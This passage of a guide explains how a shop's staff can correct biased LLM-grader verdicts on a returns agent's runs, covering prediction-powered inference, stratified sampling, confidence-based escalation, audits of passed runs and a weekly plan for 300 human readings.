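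Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, shows how badly it can go. Mistral Large graded the answers of two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, to exam questions with known answers. These are the estimates of Gemma's lead in accuracy, in percentage points:

| Subject | True lead | Uncorrected grades | Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | Correction with separate labels for each model |
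|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | +4.8 | −12.7 | −33.0 | +14.9 |
| Maths | +0.3 | −4.6 | −8.9 | −0.9 |

In biology, sharing the error rates made a wrong conclusion much worse. The grader was barely better than guessing on Gemma's answers, with recall 9 points above its false-alarm rate, compared with 38 points on Qwen's. Using separate labels gave the right direction but still overstated the lead.

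The maths result is more worrying for ordinary use. The grader's quality didn't differ significantly between the two models, yet using shared error rates turned a near tie into a clear lead for Qwen, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. The shop's grader is much better than this one, with recall 65 points above its false alarm rate, so the same mismatch would distort the comparison less. The staff should still label some runs from each agent before they decide which is better.

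### Prediction-powered inference

When the staff do have fresh labels, they can use them to correct the grader directly. Prediction-powered inference counts a failure as 1 and a good run as 0, then calculates

failure rate = average LLM verdict on the unlabelled runs + average (human verdict − LLM verdict) on the labelled runs

Suppose the grader flags 28% of the 1,800 runs that nobody labelled. In the 200 randomly chosen runs that people did label, it flags 61 and people find 62 failures. The average difference is 1 / 200, or 0.5 percentage points, and adding it to 28% gives an estimated failure rate of 28.5%. The human labels alone would give 31%. But the grader also flags a higher share of the random 200 (30.5%) than of the other runs, which suggests that the sample happened to contain more failures than usual.

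This method doesn't need the grader's recall or false-alarm rate, and it works on average even if the grader is poor. But a poor grader adds noise, so a common variant gives its verdicts less weight:

failure rate = human average + λ × (LLM average on unlabelled runs − LLM average on labelled runs)

With λ = 0 the staff ignore the grader, and with λ = 1 they use the first formula. The best λ for the shop's grader is about 0.6, which gives an estimate of 29.5%.

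Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, derive the precision of each method and prove that prediction-powered inference is more precise than Rogan–Gladen in large samples. By their formulas, the shop's 95% margins of error would be:

| Method | Margin, in points either way |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone (200 runs) | 6.2 |
| Rogan–Gladen, with error rates from the same 200 runs | 8.0 |
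| Prediction-powered inference, λ = 1 | 5.6 |
| Prediction-powered inference, best λ | 4.9 |

Rogan–Gladen does worse than ignoring the grader, because dividing by 0.65 magnifies the uncertainty in the error rates. It is mainly useful, therefore, in weeks when the staff have no fresh labels.

### How many labels a grader can save

The improvement from 6.2 to 4.9 points is useful but modest. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that the gain is often limited in this way. If a grader's agreement with people is no higher than the success rate of the agent it grades, no unbiased method of this kind can do better than having twice as many human labels. Grading more runs with the same LLM doesn't change this limit.

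The saving depends on the correlation ρ between the LLM's verdicts and people's:

greatest possible gain = 1 / (1 − ρ²)

Dorner and colleagues show that ρ² can't exceed 0.5 under their condition, so the gain can't exceed 2. The shop's grader agrees with people on 87% of runs and the agent succeeds on 80%, so the condition doesn't hold. Even so, the gain is only 1.6, so 200 labels are worth about 320. If the agent improved until it succeeded on 95% of runs, the limit would apply and the gain would fall to 1.2. The grader would then be wrong about twice as often as the agent, so most of the variation in its verdicts would come from its own mistakes.

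The proof assumes that people label a uniformly random sample and that verdicts are pass or fail. A similar limit holds for prediction-powered inference when the grader gives probabilities. The condition also applies to tasks that are about as hard to judge as to do. A grader that makes half as many mistakes as the agent could at best quadruple the value of the human labels. In experiments on two benchmarks, pass/fail verdicts more than doubled that value only when leading models of the time judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B.

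Better sampling can reduce the error of an estimate without more human labels. Liu, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores*, sorted outputs into ten bands by automatic score, had people label the same share of each band, and averaged the labels. An ordinary random sample of the same size had nearly three times the mean squared error for one question-answering system, and 7% to 62% more on three sets of human preferences. This doesn't contradict Dorner and colleagues, whose factor of two applies only to graders that are wrong at least as often as the system they grade.

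After Liu and colleagues sampled this way, even the best possible linear correction within the bands reduced the error by only another 1% to 5%. The shop could therefore skip the formulas. Its grader gives only two verdicts, so the staff would draw one in ten of the flagged runs and one in ten of the passed runs. Every run would have the same chance of selection, and a simple count of human verdicts would be about as precise as the best version in the table above.

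None of these methods lets people stop labelling. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) studies rankings built from human and LLM comparisons and finds that people could gradually stop labelling only if the LLM grader were perfect.

### Letting the grader pass on uncertain cases

The staff can't tell from a corrected total which customers are owed a refund. For decisions about single runs, they can use escalation, in which the grader decides the cases it is confident about and passes the rest to a stronger model or a person.

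Jung, Brahman and Choi (2024), in *Trust or Escalate*, show how to choose the confidence threshold. They start with a very high threshold and measure how often the grader disagrees with people on the labelled cases above it. From this they calculate an upper limit on the true disagreement rate. They then lower the threshold a little and repeat, stopping before the upper limit exceeds the chosen target.

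Suppose the shop will accept up to 5% disagreement. At one threshold, the grader is confident on 300 labelled runs and disagrees with people on 9 of them. The observed rate is 3%, and the 90% upper confidence limit is about 4.7%, so the threshold is acceptable. With 12 disagreements, the observed rate would be 4%, but the limit would be 5.9%, so the staff would need a stricter threshold.

A model's stated confidence is a poor guide to whether people would agree with its judgment. Jung and colleagues instead showed the grader examples of five people's judgments, asked it to judge as each person might, and averaged the results to estimate its confidence. On one benchmark, this more than halved the gap between GPT-4's confidence and how often it agreed with people.

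They tested the whole system on pairs of summaries, using 500 human labels to set the thresholds and aiming for 90% agreement. Cheap models judged first and passed uncertain pairs to GPT-4. The system judged 56% of pairs and reached the target in 91% of 1,000 random splits of the data. Trusting GPT-4 whenever its confidence was at least 90% covered more pairs but reached the target in only 42% of splits. Current models may be confident on a larger share of cases, but even if the shop's grader were confident on 85% of runs, the staff would have to spend all their readings on the other 300.

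The guarantee is also limited to average agreement with the human majority on the cases the grader judges, and it holds only if new cases resemble the labelled ones. It doesn't apply to any particular run or type of failure. If the grader confidently judged 1,700 runs with 95% agreement, it could still be wrong about 85 of them, and those 85 could include all 50 of the week's wrong-item refunds.

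Dorner and colleagues add that abstaining can bias an agent's score. If failed runs are harder to judge, more of them go to the queue, and the agent looks better on the runs that remain. The staff should therefore estimate the failure rate from their random sample, not from the confident verdicts.

### Auditing the runs that the grader passes

Runs that the grader misgrades with confidence never reach the queue, so people also need to read a random sample of the runs it passed. In an ordinary week, the shop's grader passes about 1,540 runs, about 100 of which are real failures.

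Having people read fewer of the runs on which the grader is most confident can either reduce error or increase it. Liu and colleagues tested a rule that does this, using the automatic scores to predict where human verdicts would vary most. The rule halved the mean squared error for one question-answering system but raised it by 72% for another. The second system's highest-scoring answers had scores close to 1, so the rule cut their human labels from 25 to 5, but people judged only 77% of those answers correct.

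The shop doesn't need a separate audit, because its random sample of 200 runs already includes about 154 that passed. A team without such a sample could read 100 passed runs a week. If it found no failures, the true failure rate among passed runs could still be as high as 3%, which for the shop would mean 46 missed failures a week.

A second reader can make the audit more reliable. When two people independently labelled 80 of the ordering agent's conversations, they disagreed about whether eight of them contained a defect. According to Zhang and colleagues, seven of the eight did, and one person had missed it.

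### Using disagreements to improve the grader

Runs where people and the grader disagree often show what the rubric is missing. For example, if the grader fails several returns as late but the staff accept them, the rubric may not say that the 30 days start at delivery.

*LLM-based Automated Grading with Human-in-the-Loop* (Li, Chu and colleagues, 2025) has the model write questions about such gaps in the rubric. Experts answer the questions that come from the model's least confident grades. A program keeps an answer only if it leads to correct grades on validation examples. Another model then adds clarifying rules but leaves the experts' original rubric unchanged. In the experiments, an LLM answered many of the questions in place of experts, so the results don't show how well the method works with people alone.

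A model grader can also find some of its weak spots without human labels. *Becoming Experienced Judges* (Jwa, Ahn and colleagues, 2026) presents Selective LWE (Learning While Evaluating), a method for graders that compare two answers. The grader judges each pair twice, with the answers in opposite orders. If it picks a different answer the second time, it writes feedback on its own reasoning and updates a set of standing instructions, which it uses to write criteria for later cases.

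They tested it with GPT-4.1 on two benchmarks of questions about images. The table gives the share of pairs that the grader judged correctly in both orders:

| Method | VL-RewardBench | Multimodal RewardBench | Relative cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed prompt | 52.9% | 74.7% | 1 |
| Update after every batch of cases | 64.6% | 72.7% | 10.9 |
| Selective LWE | 64.8% | 80.8% | 3.9 |

Updating only on inconsistent cases used fewer resources and was at least as accurate. The returns agent's grader judges one run at a time, so there are no answers to swap, but the staff could have it grade each run twice and check whether the verdict changes.

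Jwa and colleagues acknowledge that Selective LWE can't detect cases where the grader is consistent but wrong. If the shop's grader passes the same wrong-item refund every time, only a human label would reveal the mistake. The two signals therefore help find different faults.

The staff need fresh labels to test any change to the grader, whatever its source. They can run the old and new versions on next week's random sample of 200 and compare both with people's verdicts. With about 40 failures in the sample, a rise in recall from 75% to 85% means only four more failures caught, so they may need several weeks of labels to be sure of it.

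### A weekly plan for 300 readings

Each week, the programs and the LLM grader first go through all 2,000 runs. The staff then draw the random sample, before the discriminator picks anything, and divide their readings like this:

| Readings | Which runs | What the staff use them for |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | One in ten flagged runs and one in ten passed runs, at random | Estimating the failure rate, measuring the grader's errors and auditing passed runs |
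| 40 | Second readings from the random 200: about 26 where the first reader and the grader disagree, and 14 where they agree | Correcting labels and finding gaps in the rubric |
| 30 | Uncertain cases with the most money at stake | Deciding what to do for those customers |
| 30 | The discriminator's picks from the remaining runs | Finding faults to fix |

The second reader shouldn't see either earlier verdict. Including runs where the first reader and the grader agreed keeps the second reader from assuming every run is disputed.

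This plan leaves 30 readings for the discriminator's picks, down from 100. The staff lose some chances to find rare faults, but the random sample of 200 also contains about 40 failures to learn from. They could free more time by halving the random sample, but at a 20% failure rate, that would widen the margin on the weekly estimate from about 4 points to 6 and leave only about 20 failures for measuring recall.

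Uncertain cases that nobody has time to read should stay marked as undecided. Counting them as passes would hide failures and could train an optimizer to produce runs that are hard to judge.

### When the staff need new labels

The weekly sample will show gradual changes in the grader's error rates, but some events make the old rates unreliable at once:

| Event | What the staff should do |
|---|---|
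| The agent gets a new model or a substantially different prompt | Label a random sample of the new agent's runs before comparing it with the old one |
| The grader gets a new model or prompt | Regrade existing labelled runs that nobody used to tune it |
| The rubric or returns policy changes | Relabel the affected runs under the new rules, then retest the grader |
| The agent takes on new kinds of task, such as exchanges, or customers write in a new language | Label a separate sample and let people judge these runs until the grader has passed a test on them |
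| The flag rate jumps for no known reason | Read extra flagged and passed runs to find out whether the agent or the grader has changed |

Of these changes, a new grading model takes the least work to test because, as Fiedler points out, people's verdicts on the old runs still stand. A new model for the agent takes more work, since its mistakes may look different from the old agent's. The staff should not use the grader's old error rates to report the new agent's failure rate until they have labelled its first 200 runs.
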